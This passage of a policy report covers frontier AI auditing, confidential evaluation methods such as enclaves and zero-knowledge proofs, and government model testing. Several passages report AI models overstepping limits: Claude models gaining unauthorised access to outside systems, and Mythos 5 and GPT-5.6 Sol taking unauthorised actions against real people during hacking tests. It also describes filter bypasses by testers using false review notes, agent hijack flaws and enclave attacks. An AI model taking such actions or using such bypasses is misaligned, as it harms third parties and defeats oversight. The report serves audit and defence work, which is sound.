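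METR has also tried assessing several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR rated incidents on one scale for how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended and on another for how deceptive it had been. Using the same scales for every company lets readers compare incidents that each company might otherwise describe in its own terms.

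Companies sometimes find a problem because they are preparing for outside scrutiny. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed.

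Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further cases of similar or worse severity. An auditor would want to know what the initial scan missed among the other 472 million or so. The auditor could plant a hundred disguised examples of known incidents and count how many the scan catches. This would be more informative than reading a random sample, because even 3,000 clean transcripts would leave an upper bound of 0.1% on the share containing incidents, or about 472,000 transcripts.

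### Is AI speeding up a company's own research?

Some claims are difficult to audit even with good access, because it isn't clear what to measure. Claims about how much AI speeds up a developer's own research are one example. The speedup matters to outsiders because it would leave them less time to prepare for more capable models.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the critic Nathan Calvin listed the figure among worrying developments at the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was ordinary business.

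The estimate of how often Claude led the work uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude is in effect rating its own role. An auditor could ask outside engineers to rate a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings, then report how often the two sets of ratings agree. The engineers would first need a definition of "led" that they could apply consistently.

Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work would not measure how much faster the research is going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The real speed-up could be higher, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower if people spend much of the saved time checking the AI's work.

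In November 2026, OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from the record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute, would suggest that the decline should slow.

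Loss measures results, so nobody has to decide whether a person or an AI led the work. But a faster fall in loss doesn't show that AI caused the speedup, since better data, more chips or a good idea from a human researcher could have contributed. Outsiders can repeat METR's arithmetic, but they would need the models and the code to repeat OpenAI's measurements.

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI can't confirm or contradict each other because they come from different companies and measure different things. An auditor would want both kinds of evidence from the same company, and records of its staff and compute. METR had many such records for its assessment of Anthropic, but its estimate of the speed-up was still very uncertain.

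It is also hard to decide how much acceleration should cause alarm. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but Anthropic wrote that threshold, and its August report lists an updated version among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the update, but if an auditor measures a company only against its own policy, the company can change the result by changing the policy. Calvin also complained that Anthropic's newer compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

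### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The federal government made "super intelligence" its official term for AI the same day. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

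1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
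4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The fourth layer is useful because it lets auditors reach the board without relying on the managers who want to launch a product. But nobody can enforce the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law over time might make sense.

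A prominent objection to the accord is that it doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report, and it would have kept the same promise as a developer that commissioned a thorough examination.

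Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain from stricter rules about who may do this work. But the objection doesn't depend on Desai's word, because the third layer calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" without giving any test of independence. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, has recommended that auditors disclose their criteria for independence and suggested that certification may be necessary. Desai's preferred remedies, such as accreditation, deserve more suspicion than the objection, because firms that already hold accreditation would benefit most.

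The accord is a two-page statement of principles and could not be expected to include detailed rules. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, which could include a definition of independence. But the companies under audit would then be deciding what counts as an independent auditor, which is close to the original problem of companies vouching for their own safety.

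Another weakness in the third layer's wording may matter more. The auditor checks whether controls are working as intended, but a control can work as intended and still be too weak. If a company intends its monitor to review 1% of internal activity, and the monitor does so, the company passes. Audits would avoid this problem if they followed NTIA's recommendation to apply substantive criteria, drawn from broad consultation, whatever the company has claimed.

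### Who pays, and who is qualified

If a developer pays for its own audit, the auditor has a reason to keep the developer happy so that it is hired again. It can accept a narrower scope or describe a serious problem in milder language without writing anything false. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with companies and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

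All developers could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could choose each developer's auditor. Insurers could also pay, and they would have a strong interest in accurate findings because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. This works only if their policies cover harm from AI, so the plan asks governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude such harm, and to require the frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit cover for it.

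Auditors need access to the company, so changing who pays them would not make them fully independent. If a company can choose its reviewers, one who writes a harsh report may not be invited back, even if someone else paid for the review. Rules that guarantee access would help with this more than a new source of funding.

Companies can also search for a lenient auditor. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly giving a company a clean report, and their judgements are independent. A company that quietly approaches four auditors and publishes only the best result then has a 59% chance of getting at least one such report (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59). Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this. Such terms would work best if they required an announcement at the start of every audit, so that the public would notice when a company abandoned one.

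An audit's scope can mislead readers even when the auditor is honest. A company might commission an excellent audit of its filters against biological weapons but leave out the security of its model weights, and customers might take the result as approval of the whole company. Desai recommends that reports state what the assessors examined and what they excluded. Auditors should also be able to widen the scope when they find something unexpected, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

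There are also too few qualified people. An auditor of a frontier developer needs to understand how models behave, how attackers might use them, and how to examine a company's controls and records. Desai notes that technical evaluators usually understand the models and their misuse, while assurance professionals understand controls and records, and that neither background is enough for the whole job. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations work in consortia or subcontract the parts they can't do themselves.

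Stricter independence rules make the shortage of auditors worse. The plan includes cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. These would reduce the temptation to go easy on a past or future employer, but many of the people who understand frontier training best have worked for a frontier developer. A long cooling-off period would keep them out of auditing when they are needed. While the field is small, a shorter period and a ban on auditing a former employer might be a better compromise.

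To raise standards as the field grows, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. They also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. Safe harbours would protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice.

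Some commercial services already combine auditing and technical expertise. Desai describes a joint offering from AICPA, an accountants' body, and AIUC, an AI insurance company, which pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly testing is frequent by accounting standards, but a developer may replace its model several times between tests. Desai also worries that smaller developers won't be able to afford rigorous assessments, and wants the requirements to match the risk. Cost is a much weaker reason for the few companies at the frontier to avoid such assessments.

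## Can a claim be checked without exposing trade secrets or model weights?

The risk of leaked weights gives frontier developers a better reason than cost to limit what auditors see. The weights of even a very large model fit on a single hard drive, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards.

Evaluators also want to keep their questions secret, because the questions could end up in the developer's training data and those about weapons can be dangerous in themselves.

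Checking a claim about an AI model usually requires one side to risk exposing confidential information. Either the developer hands over its model or the evaluator sends its questions to the developer, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, is one of several groups trying to avoid that choice. The main tools are controlled access, cryptographic commitments, protected hardware and zero-knowledge proofs, and most serious proposals combine some of them.

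### Controlled access

Controlled access lets an evaluator examine a model without the developer handing it over. The developer vets the evaluator's staff and gives them accounts that expire. The staff work in a secure room or through an interface that allows only agreed kinds of query. The developer logs what they do, inspects anything they want to take away, and closes the accounts when they finish.

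OpenMined's PySyft software can let an evaluator test a model without seeing the real files. The evaluator writes code using mock files in the same format. The developer's staff read the code and, if they approve it, run it on the real model and give the evaluator only the result.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has studied how such access could go wrong. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts to identify seven risks. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities from its answers, tamper with it, or learn how to get past its safeguards. The other three risks are accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended.

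A developer could face most of these risks even with an honest evaluator, because the evaluator's systems may be easier to break into than the developer's. Evaluators therefore need good security of their own. In October 2026, UK AISI published an update on security changes to its frontier evaluations and on the work that remained.

The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues rates how severe each risk is for each kind of access, from simple queries to the model weights. It then assigns precautions to the developer, the evaluator or both. These follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, and assuming that someone will eventually break in. The report also calls for common names for levels of access, shared standards, and regular revision as the threats change.

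The report by Hurel and colleagues doesn't settle how much access is enough. Neither does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", because it doesn't define "sufficient". Google supported the report's project, and the ratings cover only the dangers of granting access. A developer could use them to justify refusing it, so they would be more useful alongside an estimate of what evaluators would miss at each level of access.

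Controlled access protects the developer much better than the evaluator. The developer still runs the machines, so it could read the evaluator's questions or answer them with a different model.

### Committing to a file without revealing it

A cryptographic commitment stops either side from swapping files later. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

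Before the test, the developer publishes a hash of its weights and the evaluator publishes a hash of its questions. When the evaluator retires the questions, it can release them, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm they are the originals. The developer may never release its weights, but it can let an auditor or a court recompute their hash in private.

A hash hides a file only if the file is hard to guess. An answer key for ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible versions, so the developer could hash them all and see which one matches. To prevent this, the evaluator can add a long random string to the file before hashing it, then reveal the string along with the file.

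The evaluator can also commit to many questions at once and reveal only a few. It hashes each question, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. With 1,024 questions, it can prove that a question was in the set by revealing it and ten hashes. It could show a regulator 20 questions this way and keep the other 1,004 for future tests.

A commitment shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that it was the right file or that anyone ran the committed model on the committed questions.

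### A signed score from protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside it and signs the hash with a secret key that cannot leave the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hash with that of software they have already inspected. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, they can send the enclave a secret file that only the enclave can decrypt.

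Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test a model like this. Suppose that an evaluator has 500 questions about dangerous biology and a developer wants to show that its model can answer few of them. A test along these lines would go as follows:

1. Both sides read and agree on the program that will ask the questions and grade the answers. The developer publishes a hash of its weights, and the evaluator a hash of its questions.
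2. The enclave starts and creates a new pair of keys, one public and one secret. Its attestation covers the software and the public key.
3. Each side checks the attestation, encrypts its file with the help of the public key, and uploads it.
4. The enclave decrypts the files and hashes them, so that anyone can compare the results with the published hashes.
5. It runs the test in a further sealed compartment, so that neither the model nor the evaluator's code can interfere with the rest of the process.
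6. It releases a single score, say 31 out of 500, with a signature that ties the score to the hashes of the weights, the program and the questions.
7. The signed result goes into a public log.

Releasing only a single number per run protects the weights very well. A whole-number score from 0 to 500 carries at most log₂(501) ≈ 9 bits of information. A model with 744 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, contains about 6 trillion bits, so even code designed to smuggle out the weights would need more than 600 billion runs. Releasing records of the model's internal activity as well would give evaluators far more information per run and would require tighter controls.

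The signature shows that these weights got this score on these questions with this program. It doesn't prove any of the following:

- The developer is serving this model to the public. It could test one set of weights and deploy another. Schnabl and colleagues would close this gap by running the public service in enclaves too, with an attestation for each answer.
- The test was a good one. The signature would be just as valid if the 500 questions had nothing to do with building a weapon.
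- The model did its best. It might have recognised the test, or the elicitation might have been poor.
- The product is safe. Its filters and tools affect what users can do, and the test may have left them out.
- This was the only attempt. The developer might have tested five versions and published the best score, unless the log records the start of every run.
- The grading was right. The Princeton team found the grading errors in CORE-Bench by examining individual answers. If only a total leaves the enclave, nobody can do that.

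A fairly simple way to address the last problem is to let the evaluator, but not the developer, read the model's answers. The developer then has to trust the evaluator not to misuse them.

### What the enclave trials cost

The UK institute and Anthropic tried an enclave test in 2024, using OpenMined's software and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

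That trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions, so neither side risked anything valuable. The evaluator could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but had to compress it to fit an Amazon enclave with no graphics processor. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times as much as a comparable machine without one. An ordinary graphics processor ran the uncompressed model for $0.12, about 48 times less than the enclave. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure leaves out the cost of the enclave itself.)

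Newer hardware has removed most of this penalty. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, June 2026) describes a trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters that ran on eight graphics processors. Protection typically slows ordinary use by 5–7%, but the slowdown was 33–38% with tools that record the model's internal activity. These tools make the main processor send the graphics processors one instruction at a time, and the hardware has to encrypt all of that traffic. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform, but they explain the larger slowdown openly and think better software could reduce it.

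In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. According to OpenMined, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the model "frontier class", which is generous for a small model from an older generation than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on the enclave to keep Google from seeing their prompts.

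The trials suggest that computing cost is no longer the main obstacle. Agreeing on a test and checking that the system is secure take much more effort. For example, NCC Group (2025) used ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Private AI Compute, Google's system for handling users' data in protected hardware. Few evaluators could afford that for each new system. In the United States, NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, which could lead to shared standards and save evaluators some of the cost.

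### How protected hardware can fail

An attestation covers only what the chip has hashed. The security firm Trail of Bits audited an enclave system that WhatsApp uses to process messages with AI, and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded some settings after the chip had hashed the software. An insider could have used those settings to change what the program did, and the attestation would still have looked normal. Evaluators should therefore ask for a list of everything that can affect the program but isn't hashed.

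Attackers can also target the chip itself. Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring side effects of a computation, such as its timing, and have disturbed chips to make them malfunction. The machine's owner has the most time and opportunity to try this, which is a problem for audits because the owner may be the developer being audited.

Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several vendors, which makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three vendors has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw. An attacker would need flaws in all three vendors' hardware to fake matching results, a chance of about 0.01%, but a flaw in only one to steal the weights, a chance of about 14%.

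Attestation also depends on digital signatures. Someone who could forge the manufacturer's signature could run anything on an ordinary computer and produce a convincing attestation for it. A large quantum computer could forge many of the signatures in use today, and the cryptography findings of 2026 have made replacing them more urgent. Replacing those used for attestation may be slow, because the signing keys are stored in the chips and some machines may need new hardware.

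Old results are easier to protect. If a public log recorded an attestation in 2026 and forgery became possible in 2030, the record would still be good evidence as long as nobody could have altered the log. Hashes can protect the log, and cryptographers expect good hash functions to resist attacks by quantum computers much better than today's signatures do.

### Proving which model gave an answer

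A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. For a language model, the statement is that the committed weights produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The provider publishes the model's architecture and a commitment to its weights. When a user sends a prompt, the provider returns an answer with a proof, which the user's computer checks against the commitment without access to the weights.

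Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a model's running time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where each table has n = 5,000 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the standard way takes n³ = 125 billion small multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes only 3n² = 75 million. If any entry in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the provider had to choose C before seeing r. Zero-knowledge systems apply more complex random tests to commitments, so the checker never sees the tables.

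Producing the proof takes the most computation, because the provider must account for every intermediate step. The amount needed has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) gives figures for zkLLM, a system from 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a rival system and compared it with FlashProve.

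| System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass through the model, plus 986 seconds for the commitment |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which about 16 billion work on each token | About 9 seconds on average for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

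A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. These overheads are too high to prove every chatbot reply, but low enough for an auditor to request proofs for a random sample.

FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token of the answer. Sable covers the whole reply, but it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so for now it suits open-weight models. Neither system depends on a chip manufacturer's signature, because both build their commitments from hashes. Anthropic proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean but has only tested the programs that carry it out, so bugs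 are still possible.

Proofs could help fill the biggest gap in the enclave example by showing that the model people use is the one evaluators tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this point and adds that proofs would also help developers detect tampering by insiders.

The link is weaker than it sounds because these systems prove the output of a slightly altered model. Ordinary models use arithmetic whose rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests are running. FlashProve and Sable replace it with exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 agrees with the original on the most likely next token only 86.3% of the time. If a developer serves the original but proves the whole-number version, the proof doesn't cover the answer the user received. The developer could serve the whole-number version instead, but then evaluators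 should test that version as well.

Gong and colleagues also point out that a provider can advertise a large model but fill it with weights that make most of it do nothing, so that a much smaller model produces the answers. The proofs remain valid because the answers do follow from the committed weights. This is a serious problem for customers who pay for a large model, but it matters less for safety tests, as long as the evaluators tested the same committed weights.

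Methods that need less computation check less or assume more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which a provider commits to a model's internal activity and reveals only a small part for checking. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on a model with 7 billion parameters. But the method assumes that a different model's internal activity would be recognisably different.

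*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving random samples of the original model's computation, with an allowance for rounding. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the checker samples k pieces, the chance of missing every wrong piece is (1 − σ)ᵏ. With half the work wrong and 105 samples, that chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that retried 2⁶⁴ times would have about a one in two trillion chance of escaping detection.

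Under Song's default settings, though, a provider could skip or replace just under half of the computation for every reply and still pass. Reducing this tolerance to 10% would make proofs require about 6.6 times the resources. Song argues that the likely forms of cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, would affect nearly all of the computation. That argument is reasonable for a customer worried about value for money, but a provider could change a few words of one answer and stay well within even the 10% limit.

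## How do governments test models before release?

Governments have two advantages over private evaluators in judging whether a model should be released. Their testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and lawmakers can give them the power to stop a release. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union use these advantages to very different degrees.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
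|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements with CAISSI, and a voluntary framework under an executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary agreements with developers | The AI Act, which binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU |
| Access | Often a version with reduced safeguards or none | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off | Documents first, then the model if the documents aren't enough |
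| Timing | Before and after release; up to 30 days' early access under the framework | Before and after release | Mostly after release |
| Publication | Some CAISSI reports; the framework and its benchmark are secret | Research and selected results | Confidentiality rules cover what companies hand over |
| Power to stop a release | None in the order, but the government used export controls in June 2026 | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

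### American testing by agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements with the American centre in August 2024. The centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

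The centre's mandate goes well beyond testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre will run unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess rival countries' systems, and defend American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. CAISSI therefore has an interest in the success of the companies whose models it tests. The listed risks also don't include loss of control, which was METR's main concern when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

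In June, White House officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre has published since then, but much of the recent work that NIST lists is on Chinese open-weight models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Americans can find the government's views on those models more easily than its views on an unreleased OpenAI model.

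### The June order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things, one of which was a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

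The other was a voluntary framework. A developer can use it to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early so that they can better secure critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to other trusted partners. News reports usually describe this as up to 30 days before release. If the partners then had the model for a month, the government could start testing two months before the public launch. That would be long enough for a serious examination, but probably not for a second one if the developer changed the model in the meantime.

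The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was finished, but did not disclose the document, the tests or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day, officials briefed a small group of companies. The officials had no plans to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

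Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about those briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions.
- During the review, models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Employees have limited access.
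- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, with no single office in charge.
- Companies should submit models that are close to their final form, not early versions.

Like any evaluator, the government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but that reason doesn't apply to its procedures. It could tell companies how it picks trusted partners, or how to contest a decision, without revealing anything about the test.

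The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the benchmark and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Publishing criteria would take little effort and seems clearly right. The centres would be independent of developers because they don't take their money, but they would be less independent of the government because the ones proposed work under contract to the Defense Department.

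Pressure to publish the framework has not worked so far. Five Democratic senators wrote a letter in August, described in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), a release from Senator Mark Warner's office. By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit, and Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reported it along with criticism from the group Protect Democracy. The framework was still secret a week later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

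### Partnership or licence?

On paper the arrangement is voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described the order as a partnership that encourages early access but doesn't require it. One clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model.

Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones. On 26 June the department let a few approved organisations use Mythos. Both models were available again on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare.

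At the government's request, OpenAI also limited its 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Critics argue that these events showed the voluntary arrangement was really a licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses a request. The think tank is on the left, but some of the strongest agreement comes from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created involuntary preapproval in practice, and that the events of June confirmed this.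 The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argues that a secret framework violates the rule of law.

Some evidence still supports the partnership reading. The order gave the Commerce Department no new powers, and the department could have used export controls without it. OpenAI agreed to a request. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same, but it worries that a president could use the same power to favour allies or punish critics. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that this may already have happened, since the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, but also with a real fear of the model's unusual hacking abilities.

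The licensing reading better describes what happened to the leading companies. Within one month, the government took two models off the market and restricted the launch of another, and each company waited for permission before offering its model widely. The partnership reading would be much stronger if a leading developer declined a request, released its model on schedule and suffered no penalty.

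The American arrangement can delay a product as a licence would, but it doesn't tell the public what a model had to do to pass. An ordinary licensing system would have published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful, because any workable mandatory system would need a benchmark that can detect a dangerous level of ability. That is true, but outsiders can't yet tell whether the classified benchmark can detect one.

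### The British institute

UK AISI also gets its access by agreement and has been fairly open about how it uses it. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from before February 2025, explains that the institute chose models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide. It tested whether the models could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, what effects they could have on society, such as through manipulation, whether they could act without human oversight, and whether their safeguards were weak.

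Developers usually allow little time before a launch, so the institute planned its tests in tiers:

| Tier | Methods | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days to run; 1–2 weeks including checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, some expert testing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with trials that compare people with and without the model | Several weeks |

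A worrying result at one tier of testing triggers the next. This saves effort, but a model that does badly in the automated tests because of a small token budget or poor tools may never reach the more careful ones. The institute listed this as an open question. It later found that larger token budgets can greatly raise scores on hacking tasks, which makes the problem look more serious because the light tier has the least time for elicitation.

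The institute gives its findings to the developer, who decides what to do. The institute does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science too immature.

There is some evidence that developers act on the results of government tests. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that British and American government testers had got past its filters by adding false notes that a human had already reviewed the request, a flaw it then patched. The testers also found a general method of disguising harmful exchanges, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. OpenAI reported the same month that the American testers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of a session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

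These examples are more informative than a general statement that testing was useful, because they link specific findings to specific changes. But both accounts come from the companies, which are unlikely to publicise findings they ignored.

The institute has also reported problems with its own tests. In July 2026 two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking evaluations, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. It is now building network controls and real-time monitoring.

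### The European AI Office

The EU has the clearest legal powers of the three. Under the AI Act, duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the Act, the AI Office, acting for the Commission, can ask a model's developer for documents and information. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A warning from the Act's panel of scientists can prompt such an investigation. The office can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code.

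If the office finds a serious problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in sales, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

A developer can launch a model without waiting for the office to test or approve it, so the office's first evaluation may come after millions of people have started using the model. A recall can't retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded. The office's powers are most useful when a company refuses to cooperate, whereas in that case the British institute would have to persuade the company. These powers are too new for anyone to judge how well the office will use them.

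### Which models escape testing

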